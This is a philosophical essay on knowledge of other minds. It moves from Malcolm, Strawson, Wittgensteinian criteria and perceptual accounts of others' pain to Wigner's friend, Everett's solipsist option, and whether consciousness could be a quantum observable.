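Wittgenstein's example of a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain sensation occurs supports Malcolm's objection to the argument by analogy. If the diarist cannot give "S" a meaning by looking inward, then I cannot have learned what "pain" means that way, though the argument assumes I did.

Malcolm found a second argument in Wittgenstein, which applies even if I could name my own pain privately. I can imagine a pain moving from my hand to my arm, since only its place changes. But to imagine your pain, I have to imagine one that I do not feel. If I learned what pain is only by feeling it, I do not know what to leave out and what to keep.

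Malcolm proposes instead that children learn the word "pain" together with the behaviour that expresses pain, so they learn when to apply it to other people. If a man cries out and clutches his hand, I can say that he is in pain unless something counts against it, such as a wink, an exaggerated cry or the lack of any plausible cause. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on other minds, this led to the view that explaining how I can think about other minds also explains how I know about them.

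But learning when to apply a word doesn't guarantee that it is true of anything. Children in a village that believed in witches could have become very good at learning when to call someone a witch, even though there were no witches. Malcolm could answer that "pain", unlike "witch", gets its meaning from actual cases of pain, so some of the cases must be genuine. But a solipsist can agree and suggest that the genuine cases were all mine. Adults could have taught me the word only when I had fallen over myself.

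### Strawson on persons

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that I can ascribe experiences to myself only if I can ascribe them to others. In a summary quoted in Latta's *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, he adds that I can ascribe experiences to others only if I can identify those others, and that I cannot identify them if all I have to go on is that they are subjects of experience. I could not say which of two bodiless minds with similar thoughts I meant.

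Strawson concluded that the concept of a person is "primitive", meaning that a person is a single thing with both thoughts and a body, and that we do not form the concept by adding a mind to a body. If he is right, the argument by analogy wrongly assumes that I first understand what it is for me to have experiences and only then wonder whether anyone else has them.

Strawson's first step is weaker than it sounds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) points out that, by Strawson's own account, it is a purely logical point that applies to every property. To think that my house is haunted, I must understand what it would be for another house to be haunted, but no other house has to be haunted. Strawson also requires only that I be "prepared" to ascribe experiences to others, which a sole survivor could be.

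The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even this requires too much. When I say "I am in pain", I do not first notice a pain and then work out that it is mine and not someone else's. Wittgenstein thought the remark is "no more a statement about a particular person than moaning is". If so, I can say it without contrasting myself with anyone.

To reach knowledge of other people, Strawson needs his further claim that our grounds for ascribing at least some mental states to others are "logically adequate criteria". Only then would someone's behaviour settle whether they are in pain. But Strawson set out to describe how we think, and a sceptic who asks whether that way of thinking is correct will want a reason to accept the criteria. Snowdon, in *‘Persons’ and Persons*, calls some of Strawson's main arguments dubious but his description of our concept of a person accurate and insightful.

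### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein contrasted criteria with symptoms. A symptom is evidence because we have learned from experience that it goes with something, as wet pavements go with rain. A criterion is part of a word's meaning, so someone who does not accept it as a reason for using the word does not understand the word. On this view, groaning and clutching a wound are criteria of pain. They do not entail pain, because people can pretend, but their connection to pain is part of what the word "pain" means.

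The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a cartoonist who, to draw an angry table, has to give it something like a human face, because we otherwise have no idea what anger would look like in a table. The example is good evidence that we connect the idea of anger with certain kinds of behaviour, but weaker evidence that anything that behaves this way is angry, since the drawing is not angry.

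Chihara and Fodor attacked the appeal to criteria in *Operationalism and ordinary language* (1965), which calls Wittgenstein's position "logical behaviorism". They thought the argument for criteria assumed that I can tell from someone's behaviour that they are in pain only if the behaviour is a criterion of pain or I have found that the two go together. They pointed out a third possibility, which is that mental states may belong to a theory that explains behaviour well, as particles belong to a theory that explains the trails in a cloud chamber. Pargetter later relied on this possibility. Chihara and Fodor agreed that children do not learn about mental states by introspection, but suggested that children learn to use mental states to explain what people do.

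This is a good objection to the claim that there must be criteria. But it leads back to inference to the best explanation, which gives us more reason to think that other people have beliefs and desires than that they have experiences. It also assumes that mental states lie behind behaviour and cause it, which defenders of criteria reject.

Defenders of criteria disagree about whether further evidence can overturn a claim based on them. Crispin Wright holds that it can. If Tom shows the criteria of pain and I know of nothing that suggests otherwise, I am entitled to claim that he is in pain, though I may later learn that I was wrong. My claim could still be false, and Wright accepts that this leaves room for a form of scepticism that comes with making any assertion.

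John McDowell finds this unsatisfactory, because if everything I have to go on is compatible with Tom's feeling nothing, it is hard to see how I could know that he is in pain. McDowell therefore says that if Tom is pretending, he only seems to meet the criteria for pain. A burn from a lamp may look just like sunburn, but it is not sunburn, because sunburn has to come from the sun. In the same way, a groan expresses pain only if the person is in pain, though a faked groan may sound exactly the same.

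### Seeing that someone is angry

McDowell uses this idea to argue that we sometimes "literally perceive" that another person is in pain. He means that I perceive the person expressing the pain, not that I feel it myself. Nobody can express a pain they do not have, so my experience is either of someone expressing pain or of someone who only seems to be. I cannot always tell which, but it does not follow that I have the same evidence in both cases.

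This blocks the sceptic's argument from error, which needs that step. A very drunk person may feel sure of being sober, but a sober person can still know that they are sober. McDowell accepts that my ability to recognise pain is fallible, but denies that its failures show that I never learn anything when it succeeds.

One difficulty is that a face looks the same in a photograph whether or not the person is angry. Stout argues in *Seeing the anger in someone's face* that I can see anger in a facial expression only if the expression is a process, not the fixed arrangement of features that the process produces. I would then see the anger in, for example, the way a face changes as someone interrupts, and a single photograph might not be enough.

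The German philosopher Max Scheler had defended a similar view in 1913. He held that we are directly acquainted with someone's joy in their laughter and with their shame in their blushing, and that we think otherwise only because of a theory about what the senses can register. In his example of a crying child, one person sees the face but not the distress, another sees the distress but is indifferent, and a third sees it and is moved.

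Edith Stein, also a phenomenologist, accepted that we do not infer other people's experiences but thought Scheler had made them too accessible. On her view, I am aware of a child's distress as someone else's, and always imperfectly. If I understood it perfectly, I would be the child. Stein can therefore reject the inference and still hold that I know my own pain differently from how I know yours.

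Dretske distinguishes seeing a thing from seeing that something is so. I can see from a metal rod's glow that it is hot, without seeing the heat. Likewise, Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, provided that in those circumstances he would look angry to her only if he was. His wife may meet this condition when a stranger would not, because she knows how he looks when he is angry.

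According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held that we can know what another person feels, but can only presuppose that they are a thinking, feeling being. He could hold this because he rejected closure, the principle that if we know something, we also know whatever we recognise follows from it. Quassim Cassam holds that we can know both. He agrees with Dretske that we need not see a person's anger itself to know that they are angry, but adopts McDowell's view that behaviour can reveal a state of mind and is not just a reliable sign of it.

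### The actor and the automaton

Suppose a medical school hires an actor to play a patient, and no doctor could distinguish her groans from real ones. Her case does not threaten Malcolm's or Strawson's position, since anyone who fakes pain has a mind. Wright would say that a student who takes her for a patient has made a reasonable but false claim. McDowell and Scheler can say that there was no pain in her behaviour for the student to perceive.

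The case is harder if she tears a muscle mid-performance and her groans become genuine. On Dretske's account, the student does not see that she is in pain, because she would have groaned in the same way without the injury. On McDowell's, her groans now express pain, so the student seems able to perceive it. But crediting the student with knowledge is odd, since the same groans would have produced the same belief a minute earlier. McDowell could answer that the student's ability to recognise pain does not work properly around perfect actors, but he then needs something like Dretske's condition to explain why.

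We can replace the actor with an automaton that looks human and passes every test of behaviour but feels nothing. Some defenders of criteria will deny that such an automaton is possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, holds that shouting, gesticulating and going red in the face is "part of what it is to be angry". If such behaviour is enough for anger, the automaton is angry. But this view is hard to distinguish from behaviourism, and it faces the same objection from machines that only look up their replies. If the behaviour is not enough, the automaton may feel nothing, and I need to know that my neighbours are different.

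Strawson and Malcolm do not provide that knowledge. Wittgenstein wrote that we can ascribe sensations only to living human beings and to what behaves like them. The automaton behaves like them, so saying that it is in pain makes sense but is false. On Wright's account, I am entitled to claim that it is in pain until I find out that it is an automaton. An epistemological solipsist can accept that I have the same entitlement to claim that other people are in pain.

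McDowell's account gives a better but conditional result. If my neighbour has a mind and is groaning in pain, I can know this by perceiving it, and the possibility of automata does not remove that knowledge. An automaton's groans express nothing, so I learn nothing about pain from them. A solipsist cannot refute this account without assuming that behaviour is neutral between having a mind and lacking one. But the account gives me no independent way to check that my neighbour is not an automaton.

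Dretske concedes more to the solipsist. He thinks Sally can see that Tom is angry if there are no automata around, but he agrees with the epistemological solipsist that she does not know that Tom has a mind.

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell would say that the automaton shows what is wrong with looking for knowledge of other minds. In his view, criteria determine what counts as pain, but not whether there is any. The automaton can therefore meet them all, and more evidence of the same kind will not help. Cavell follows Wittgenstein's remark "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul". He gives priority to acknowledging other people, which I do by answering them, comforting them or apologising to them rather than by finding something out.

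Cavell adds that the problem has two sides, since you have as much difficulty knowing me as I have knowing you. He thinks the sceptic is afraid of not being understood, and mistakes this fear for something hidden in other people. This may explain why scepticism about other minds is more disturbing than scepticism about tables. It does not show that the sceptic is wrong, because I could acknowledge an automaton as warmly as a person. An epistemological solipsist could also agree with Cavell about how to treat people and still deny that anyone knows other people have minds.

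## Wigner's friend and Wigner's argument

Most arguments about other minds assume that a friend's body would behave the same way whether or not she had experiences. Wigner doubted this. In his 1961 essay, he imagined a friend who looks at a quantum system while he stays outside, and he argued that if she is conscious, the equations that work for atoms must fail for her. The argument requires only a little quantum mechanics, which can be introduced with a single electron.

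### One electron

Electrons have a property called spin. Measuring an electron's spin along a vertical line always gives one of two results, up or down. Let ψ1 be the state of an electron that is certain to give "up", and ψ2 the state of one that is certain to give "down".

A quantum state is the mathematical object from which quantum mechanics computes the probabilities of measurement results. We can draw the state of the spin as an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper, with ψ1 pointing east and ψ2 pointing north. (These are directions on the paper, not in the laboratory.) An arrow that points somewhere between them is a superposition, a weighted sum of the two states:

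αψ1 + βψ2, where |α|² + |β|² = 1

The weights can be complex numbers, which a drawing cannot show, but ordinary numbers are enough here. The Born rule gives the probability of "up" as |α|² and the probability of "down" as |β|². For an arrow pointing north-east, both weights are 1/√2, so both probabilities are ½.

An observable is a measurable quantity. Quantum mechanics represents it by a self-adjoint operator, which in this example amounts to a pair of perpendicular arrows, each with a result attached. For vertical spin, the arrows are east and north. Horizontal spin is a different observable, whose arrows are north-east, (ψ1 + ψ2)/√2, for the result "right" and south-east, (ψ1 − ψ2)/√2, for "left". To find the probability of a result, we project the electron's arrow onto the arrow for that result and square the length of the projection. The arrow for state ψ1 is at 45 degrees to both horizontal-spin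 arrows, so measuring the horizontal spin of an electron in that state gives "right" half the time.

An electron in the north-east state is in a superposition of up and down, which is different from being in one of them without our knowing which. The second case would be a mixture, a system that is in one of several states with a probability for each. Vertical measurements cannot distinguish the two, because both give "up" half the time. In horizontal measurements, the superposition gives "right" every time, while the mixture gives it only half the time.

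Textbooks give two rules for how states change, which go back to John von Neumann's 1932 treatise on quantum mechanics. An isolated system undergoes unitary evolution, which is continuous, reversible and linear. "Linear" means that if a process turns ψ1 into one state and ψ2 into another, it turns a superposition of ψ1 and ψ2 into a superposition of those two new states, with the same weights. When someone measures the system, its state collapses, which means it jumps at random to the arrow for the result obtained. Repeating the measurement immediately therefore gives the same result.

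According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, the standard theory leaves "measurement" undefined, so it does not specify when to apply which rule. This gap creates the measurement problem. Measuring devices and the people who read them consist of atoms, and if unitary evolution applies to them as it does to other physical systems, nothing ever collapses.

### A boundary that can move

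Von Neumann thought physicists must always divide the world into an observed part and an observer, but are largely free to choose where to draw the line. In an example quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Locating the Heisenberg/von Neumann "Cut" (the Schnitt)*, he follows the reading of a thermometer from the mercury to the scale, the retina and the brain, and adds that "at some time we must say: and this is perceived by the observer".

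He proved that the choice makes no difference to the statistics of the system being measured. Suppose a device flashes if the electron's spin is up and stays dark if it is down. If we put the boundary between the electron and the device, the electron collapses to ψ1 with probability |α|². If we count the device as part of the observed system, linearity gives a joint state with two terms, "spin up, device flashes" with weight α and "spin down, device dark" with weight β. When someone looks at the device, this state collapses to the first term, again with probability |α|². *The Problem of Measurement in Quantum Mechanics* (1964) adds that including more and more observers in the observed system only moves the boundary and never removes the need for collapse.

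The joint state is entangled, so neither the electron nor the device has a definite state of its own. Von Neumann's proof covers measurements on the electron but not every measurement on the electron and the device together, and Wigner's case depends on one that the proof does not cover.

Many physicists have credited von Neumann with the view that consciousness causes collapse. Laudisa (2025), in *Between Myth and History*, argues that the text does not support this. Von Neumann wrote that the "how" of collapse was still unexplained, and his remarks on subjective perception fill about four of the book's 445 pages. If the place where we apply collapse is a matter of convention, it is also hard to see how collapse could be a physical event with a definite cause. Von Neumann did assert a principle of "psycho-physical parallelism", under which every perception must have corresponding events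 in the physical world. This principle allows the boundary to move into the observer's body. Laudisa notes that Wigner cited von Neumann's chapter on measurement only for the movable boundary.

In 1939, the physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer gave the observer's mind a larger part. They considered an object, a device and an observer, whose joint state after a measurement is a superposition with one term for each possible result. To anyone outside, the observer is one more entangled system. But they wrote that the observer has a "faculty of introspection" and can say "I am in the state" that goes with a particular result. They conclude that this knowledge gives the observer the right "to cut the chain of statistical correlations" (quoted in Dieks 2018, *Quantum Mechanics and Perspectivalism*). By doing so, the observer establishes "his own framework of objectivity" (quoted in *Wave Function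 Realism and the Mathematization of Nature*, 2026).

I can know by introspection only which result I have seen, just as I can feel only my own toothache. On London and Bauer's account, each of us can therefore cut our own chain, but you and I are left with different descriptions of your laboratory.

Readers of London and Bauer disagree about whether introspection is supposed to change anything physical. The philosopher Steven French argues that it is not, citing London's study of phenomenology, the philosophical analysis of experience from the subject's point of view. He reads introspection as an act of reflection in which the observer and the result become distinct from each other, while the entangled state remains correct for outsiders. Pienaar (2025), in *French on London and Bauer, and QBism*, finds this convincing as history, but objects that French's contrast between an "internal" and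 an "external" view brings back the Cartesian division between mind and world that phenomenologists reject. Dieks objects that consciousness seems to enter the theory only because London and Bauer needed something to reconcile linear equations with definite results.

### The friend looks

Wigner's essay came out in a collection subtitled "An anthology of partly-baked ideas", and Mackintosh (2019), in *Wigner's friend in context*, thinks later reprints should have mentioned this. In the essay, Wigner asks what happens if he lets a friend make an observation for him. *QBism, Where Next?* (Fuchs, 2023) and *Open Problems in Relational Quantum Mechanics* (Laudisa, 2017) both quote the argument at length.

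The friend watches for a flash. Let χ1 be the state in which the friend will answer "yes" to the question "Have you seen a flash?", and χ2 the state in which the answer will be "no". An electron in state ψ1 produces a flash, so it leads to the joint state ψ1χ1. An electron in state ψ2 produces none, so it leads to ψ2χ2. By linearity, if the electron starts in the superposition αψ1 + βψ2, the joint state after the friend has looked is:

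Φ = α(ψ1χ1) + β(ψ2χ2)

Wigner does not mention a measuring device. Lawrence (2025), in *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios*, finds this unrealistic, since something would have to amplify the signal before anyone could see it. Including a device changes little, because it only adds a factor to each term.

If Wigner now asks the friend about the flash, the friend answers "yes" with probability |α|², and after that answer the electron behaves as if it were in state ψ1. The friend never says "yes" about an electron that behaves as if it were in state ψ2, because Φ contains no term ψ2χ1. Wigner was satisfied with this "so long as I maintain my privileged position as ultimate observer".

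Wigner then asks what the friend felt about the flash before the first question. The friend will reply, "I told you already", and repeat the answer. Wigner takes this to show that the matter was already decided in the friend's mind. If so, he argues, the joint state before the first question was either ψ1χ1 or ψ2χ2, and not Φ.

### A test on the friend and the electron together

Wigner's two descriptions conflict because Φ does not merely express his ignorance of which result the friend saw. The horizontal measurement on the electron showed why a superposition differs from such ignorance, and a similar measurement on the friend and the electron together can distinguish Φ from a mixture of ψ1χ1 and ψ2χ2.

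This example uses equal weights, so α and β are both 1/√2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an observable with the result +1 for Φ and −1 for the state with a minus sign between its two terms. If the joint state is Φ, the result is certain to be +1. If the joint state is ψ1χ1, the probability of +1 is the square of that term's weight in Φ, which is (1/√2)² = ½. The probability is also ½ for ψ2χ2, so a mixture of the two gives +1 with probability ½.

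| Measurement | Probability if the state is Φ | Probability if it is the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| The friend answers "yes" | ½ | ½ |
| The electron's vertical spin is up | ½ | ½ |
| The electron's horizontal spin is right | ½ | ½ |
| The joint test gives +1 | 1 | ½ |

The joint test can distinguish Φ from the mixture, but no measurement on the electron alone or the friend alone can. A single result of −1 would rule out Φ. If the weights are equal, the mixture has less than a one in a thousand chance of giving +1 in all of ten runs. Unequal weights make the test less sensitive, because the mixture then gives +1 with probability |α|⁴ + |β|⁴, which is 0.82 if the friend has a 90 per cent chance of seeing a flash.

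The test does not reveal what the friend saw, and it may destroy the evidence. After either result, the joint state is an equal superposition of the two terms. A friend who had seen a flash would then have an even chance of sincerely reporting that there was no flash.

Only a superobserver, an outside observer who can carry out any quantum operation on the friend and the laboratory, could perform such a test. *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) acknowledges that many physicists find such control hard to believe, since it may never be possible in practice. Mackintosh goes further and denies that the friend and the electron have a joint state at all, because a "living, breathing, perspiring friend" has no fixed number of particles, so there is no definite equation for the friend's state to satisfy.

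Sealing the room answers part of this objection, because the joint system can then include the air the friend breathes. It also makes the test much harder, since the superobserver must control every molecule in the room. Physicists have nonetheless put systems much larger than an electron into superpositions of distinguishable states, and Dieks reports that measurements on them agree with the superposition and not the mixture. Up to what size this holds is an empirical question. Wigner accepted that Φ is correct if an atom takes the friend's place, so he expected the joint test to give +1 every time for an atom but not for a person.

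### The argument in steps

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, observe that Wigner's reasoning was not a rigorous theorem, unlike some recent versions with several observers. We can set it out like this:

1. If the linear equations apply to my friend, the joint state before I ask is Φ.
2. Before I ask, my friend has already either seen a flash or seen none.
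3. If my friend has already either seen a flash or seen none, the joint state is ψ1χ1 or ψ2χ2, and not Φ.
4. So the linear equations do not apply to my friend.
5. They would apply to an atom in my friend's place.
6. The difference that matters between my friend and an atom is that my friend is conscious.
7. So the equations are not linear for conscious beings.

The friend's own report, which Wigner uses to support the second premise, is no evidence against Φ. Suppose a friend in state χ1 will say "Yes, and I knew before you asked", and a friend in state χ2 will say "No, and I knew before you asked". By linearity, a friend who is part of the superposition is certain to give one of these answers, and both include the claim to have known. The friend's words are equally probable on either hypothesis, so they favour neither, by the same reasoning that counted against the puppets.

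Wigner's better reason for the premise is that his friend has "the same types of impressions and sensations as I". He knows from his own case that he can see a flash before anyone asks him about it. If Φ were correct, he says, the friend would have been "in a state of suspended animation" until Wigner asked. A claim about the equations of physics thus rests on something like the argument by analogy, and Wigner can be no surer of his conclusion than he is that his friend's experience resembles his own.

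*Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, a study of the 1927 Solvay conference, explains why Wigner could not accept the reply that the friend has a definite experience only when someone is going to ask about it, and not when a superobserver is going to perform the joint test. If Wigner merely asks the friend, he has to take the answer as showing what was in the friend's mind before Wigner decided whether to ask or to perform the test. Otherwise the friend's experience would depend on a decision that Wigner had not yet made.

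Wigner saw another way to avoid the contradiction. He granted that orthodox quantum mechanics is consistent if it is meaningless to ask whether the friend's consciousness contained the impression of a flash before Wigner asked about it. He rejected this view as "approaching solipsism" and added that few people would accept it in their hearts.

"Approaching" is the right word, because someone could hold that the friend is conscious before looking and after answering, and deny only that there is a fact about what the friend experiences in between. That view is odd, but much weaker than solipsism. Treating the question of what the friend experiences as meaningless comes closest to conceptual solipsism. Metaphysical solipsism would remove the contradiction more directly, because there is no contradiction if only Wigner is conscious, as Marchildon (2019) points out in *What Kind of a Friend Is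 Wigner's?*.

Epistemological solipsism is not a way to avoid Wigner's conclusion. Someone can accept that the linear equations fail if the friend is conscious without knowing whether the friend is conscious, and so without knowing whether the equations fail in this case.

The step from people to consciousness is also open to doubt. Mackintosh objects that Wigner ignores the vast difference in complexity between a friend and an atom. A person is also large, warm and made of an enormous number of particles. Any of these properties might explain why the equations fail, if they do. To single out consciousness, Wigner would have to compare the friend with something just as large and complex that has no experiences.

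Wigner later abandoned the idea that consciousness causes collapse, and seems never to have held it as a doctrine. *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy in the Research on the Foundations of Quantum Physics* quotes Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist who worked closely with Wigner, as saying that it is a historical error to speak of "The Wigner solution" without regard to Wigner's "exploratory attitude".

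### Everett's solipsist alternative

The American physicist Hugh Everett told a similar story five years before Wigner, in the long draft of his doctoral thesis. He gave the draft to his adviser, John Wheeler, in January 1956, and Everett, Wheeler and colleagues published it in *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1973).

Everett describes an "amusing, but extremely hypothetical drama" in which an observer, A, sits in an isolated room in space, measures a system and writes the result in a notebook. Outside, B knows the state of the entire room before the measurement and uses unitary evolution to calculate its state a week later. The calculated state is a superposition of different notebook entries. After the week, B opens the door, reads the notebook and patronisingly tells A that nothing had been decided until that moment, so A owes his objective existence to B. A is not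 grateful and replies that, if B is right, B has no reason to feel complacent, because the whole scene may depend on what yet another observer does later.

Everett lists five ways to avoid the paradox. One, which he calls the solipsist position, is "to postulate the existence of only one observer in the universe". On this view, everything else, including other people, evolves unitarily except when that observer looks at it. Everett calls this view "quite consistent", but says that someone who holds it must feel uneasy when writing textbooks that explain collapse to readers it does not apply to.

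The solipsist position is consistent because the paradox requires two people who collapse states by observing. If I am the only one who does, then Φ is correct until I ask my friend, and my friend is wrong to think that anything collapsed earlier. All my predictions about my own results agree with the textbook's, and I can expect the joint test to give +1 every time. Quantum mechanics therefore gives me no evidence against the position. Everett's joke about textbooks and Wigner's appeal to what people believe in their hearts are reasons why almost nobody would live by it, but they do not refute it.

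The position is also narrower than solipsism about minds. It implies that only my observations collapse the wave function, but this alone does not imply that other people have no thoughts or feelings. A defender who accepts that they do have them would have to explain what someone is thinking while in a superposition of seeing a flash and not seeing one.

Another of Everett's alternatives is to limit quantum mechanics so that it does not apply to observers, as Wigner would later propose. Everett rejected this. If the limit depends on size, someone has to say how many particles it takes to make a measuring device. If the limit applies only to living observers, it violates von Neumann's parallelism between perceptions and physical events. Everett thought we should be able to conceive of a machine that obeys ordinary physical laws and that we would be willing to call an observer.

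One could also deny that B could ever know the state of the room. Everett replied that some measurement would always determine the state without disturbing A, and that the argument does not require B to know the state. If B merely believes that the room has some state and that this state evolves unitarily, B must also believe that A's result was not random.

The remaining two alternatives are to add hidden facts to the quantum state and to give up collapse altogether, as Everett did.

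### Which premise to reject

Others besides Wigner have given up linear equations, but usually without appealing to consciousness. In theories of spontaneous localisation, each particle has a tiny chance of collapsing to a definite position at any moment, whether or not anyone is looking. Marchildon gives a typical chance of 10⁻¹⁶ per particle per second. At that rate, an atom of about 100 particles has only about a one in a hundred billion chance of collapsing during a thousand-second measurement, while a device with 10²⁵ particles will collapse within about a nanosecond. The friend's result therefore becomes definite almost at once, for the same reason a camera's would. These theories accept that the linear equations fail for the friend, but reject Wigner's premise that consciousness is the cause.

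*Duality and measurement* (2026), which defends the Copenhagen interpretation associated with Niels Bohr, also gives the friend's body no special status. It argues that the friend completes the measurement before Wigner opens the laboratory, so the system already has a definite state. On this view, the superposition would be more than a formality only if Wigner had a device designed to detect quantum effects in the friend's body. But the joint test needs such a device, so a defender of this reply has to say what the result would be.

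Lawrence thinks that decoherence, the spread of entanglement from a system into its surroundings, also removes the paradox. A real measuring device constantly interacts with air and light, which makes any difference between Φ and the mixture undetectable in practice. This explains why nobody notices superpositions of friends, but it does not show that only one term survives, because a superobserver who also controlled the surroundings could in principle still perform the test.

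The many-worlds interpretation, which grew out of Everett's work, keeps the linear equations and rejects the premise that the friend has seen one result and not the other. After the measurement there are two copies of the friend, one who saw a flash and one who did not. Neither is in suspended animation, so the view does not deny the friend's mind, and each copy will truthfully say that the answer was settled before Wigner asked. Dieks adds that the split need not extend beyond the laboratory immediately, so Wigner can still expect +1 from the joint test.

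Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics rejects the same premise in a different way. The result is definite relative to the friend, but not relative to Wigner until he interacts with the friend or the electron. There is therefore no absolute fact about the result, meaning a fact that holds without reference to any observer, world or system. Any physical object can be an observer in this theory, so consciousness plays no part. Laudisa objects that the theory relabels the problem instead of solving it, because the state still collapses in the friend's description and adding "relative to the friend" does not explain why.

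In the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, the linear equations always hold and the friend gets a single result, but it doesn't follow that the state is ψ1χ1 or ψ2χ2. Particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state guides their motion without ever collapsing. If the friend has seen a flash, the particles in the friend's brain are arranged in a way that corresponds to "yes", although the joint state is still Φ. The joint test gives +1 every time, because the unoccupied part of the state still affects how the particles move. Wigner's third premise therefore needs the further assumption that the quantum state completely describes the friend and the electron.

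QBists reject that step because they treat quantum states as personal judgements. They take Φ to express what Wigner should expect from his own future measurements, not to describe what is happening in the laboratory. Fuchs argues that Wigner began with much the same idea, since he called the quantum state a summary of past impressions that helps to predict later ones. On this view, Φ cannot imply that the friend is in suspended animation, because it is not about the friend's experience.

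The joint test makes this reply harder to accept. If Wigner believes that his friend has seen either a flash or no flash, and that the test gives +1 with probability ½ in each case, it seems he should expect +1 with probability ½ overall. But Φ assigns +1 probability 1. In *Respecting One's Fellow*, DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2020) discuss a similar problem in the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass through a screen with two openings. An agent can average over the two slits in the ordinary way only if they check which slit each particle goes through. Otherwise, the probabilities for the slits refer to a measurement that the agent never makes. By the same reasoning, Wigner cannot average over his friend's results if he has not asked about them.

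The cases differ because the friend has looked for the flash, while nobody has looked at the slits. QBists answer that the friend's result is a personal experience, which Wigner cannot use as a fact in his own calculations before he asks. *Against (unitary) interpretation (of quantum mechanics)* (2024) quotes them as saying that Wigner can assign Φ and still "grant his friend a conscious experience" of one result. It argues that this makes QBism a hidden-variable theory in all but name, because the friend's experience is then a definite fact that Φ leaves out and that Wigner discovers when he asks.

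## Whether consciousness can be a physical observable

The friend may have an experience that Φ leaves out. Wigner doubted that the physics of his day could detect such an experience the way it detects an electron's spin. In an extract reproduced by Laussy, he asks what his own sensations are, given the most complete description of his body, or how probable each of several possible sensations is. He thought the question clear and important, but about a concept "which does not exist in present-day physics or chemistry". Physicists have operators for position, momentum and spin, but nobody has written one for a sensation such as the taste of coffee.

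### Three things to look for

There are three different things that Wigner might want to find out about his friend:

- **The record:** did the friend see a flash or no flash?
- **Definiteness:** did the friend see one or the other, whichever it was?
- **Consciousness:** is there anything it is like to be the friend?

In ordinary cases, a definite record and consciousness can each occur without the other. A camera can hold a definite record of a flash, though few people think it is conscious. A friend who was daydreaming during the flash is conscious but has no record of it. A philosophical zombie in the friend's place would have a definite record but no experience.

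Physicists know in principle how to look for a record, because it is an arrangement of ink, magnetised particles or brain cells. They can also check that a record exists without reading it, just as someone can see that a ballot paper has been marked without seeing which box the voter chose. Consciousness is harder to look for, because physicists would first have to say which physical quantity to measure.

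### Same state, same statistics

In symbols, the Born rule gives the probability of a result in state ψ as ⟨ψ|P|ψ⟩, where P is the operator that projects onto the arrow for that result. The formula has no place for a further fact about who is having experiences. An argument follows:

1. The probabilities of all measurement results depend only on the physical state and the observable.
2. Suppose that two beings could be in the same physical state although only one of them is conscious.
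3. Every measurement would then have the same probabilities for both.
4. So no observable would tell them apart.

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, discusses a similar case, in which a machine of a kind imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit scans Bob and builds a perfect physical copy of him. Kent notes that we do not know that the copy would be conscious, and that some dualists would expect it to have no mind. Kent also notes that if Bob's consciousness depends on his precise quantum state, the machine may be impossible, because the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. The argument does not depend on such a machine, because it requires only that two beings could share a state.

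Such a pair could not exist if identity theorists are right that pain is a state of the brain, and the argument does not show otherwise. It does show that anyone who claims to measure consciousness must assume a law specifying which physical states come with experience. One such law is Chalmers's proposal that awareness always comes with experience. The instrument would detect awareness, and we would infer the experience from the law. A smoke alarm also detects fires indirectly, but we can check alarms against fires, whereas I can compare brain states with experience only in my own case.

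Wigner had a law of this kind in mind. He expected sensations to be simple when their physical and chemical basis is simple, and rich when it is as complex as a human body. He suggested observing infants as one way to investigate, since we might sense consciousness awakening in them. But an observer sees only an infant's movements and, with the right equipment, its brain. To tell when consciousness awakens, the observer would already need to know which changes in the brain matter.

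The first premise needs two qualifications. In pilot-wave theory, the physical state includes the particles' positions, so we must assume that the two beings share those too. The premise would also fail over time if consciousness changed how physical states develop. A conscious being and its unconscious double could then start in the same state and end up in different ones, and later measurements might distinguish them. So if Wigner's proposal that the equations fail for conscious beings were true, consciousness would have a physical sign.

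### What linearity adds

Suppose that we have found the law, and that it gives us a yes/no observable C for consciousness. A friend who has seen a flash is conscious, and so is a friend who has seen none, so C must be certain to answer "yes" in both ψ1χ1 and ψ2χ2. In the mathematics, this means that C leaves both states unchanged. Operators are linear, so:

C(αψ1χ1 + βψ2χ2) = αCψ1χ1 + βCψ2χ2 = αψ1χ1 + βψ2χ2

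C therefore leaves Φ unchanged too, and measuring C on the superposed friend is certain to give "yes". The states for which "yes" is certain are like arrows lying flat on a table, since every weighted sum of such arrows also lies flat on it. So measuring C cannot show that the friend in Φ is in "suspended animation".

A less reliable instrument would not help. If it reads "yes" 99 per cent of the time for each of the two results, it must read "yes" at least 98 per cent of the time for Φ. We could instead build an instrument that always reads "no" for Φ, but with equal weights it would also read "no" at least half the time for a friend who had simply seen a flash.

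Nobody can consistently hold that consciousness is an observable, that it is present after either result, and that it is absent in the superposition. This does not prove that a friend in state Φ would be conscious, because someone who shares Wigner's view that such a friend would experience nothing can conclude that consciousness is not an observable. Wigner avoided the problem by denying that a conscious friend is ever in state Φ.

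Let R be the observable for the record, with the value +1 for ψ1χ1 and −1 for ψ2χ2, and let T be the joint test for equal weights, which swaps the two states. Applying T and then R to ψ1χ1 gives −ψ2χ2, while applying R and then T gives +ψ2χ2. R and T therefore do not commute, and measuring either one disturbs the other. Brukner (2018) uses this pair of observables in *A no-go theorem for observer-independent facts*. C, by contrast, multiplies both terms by one, so Wigner could measure it without affecting the joint test.

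| Question about the friend | Answer after a flash | Answer after no flash | Answer in Φ (equal weights) | Can Wigner ask it and still do the joint test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the friend see? | "flash" | "no flash" | either, with probability ½ | No |
| Did the friend see something definite? | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" | Yes |
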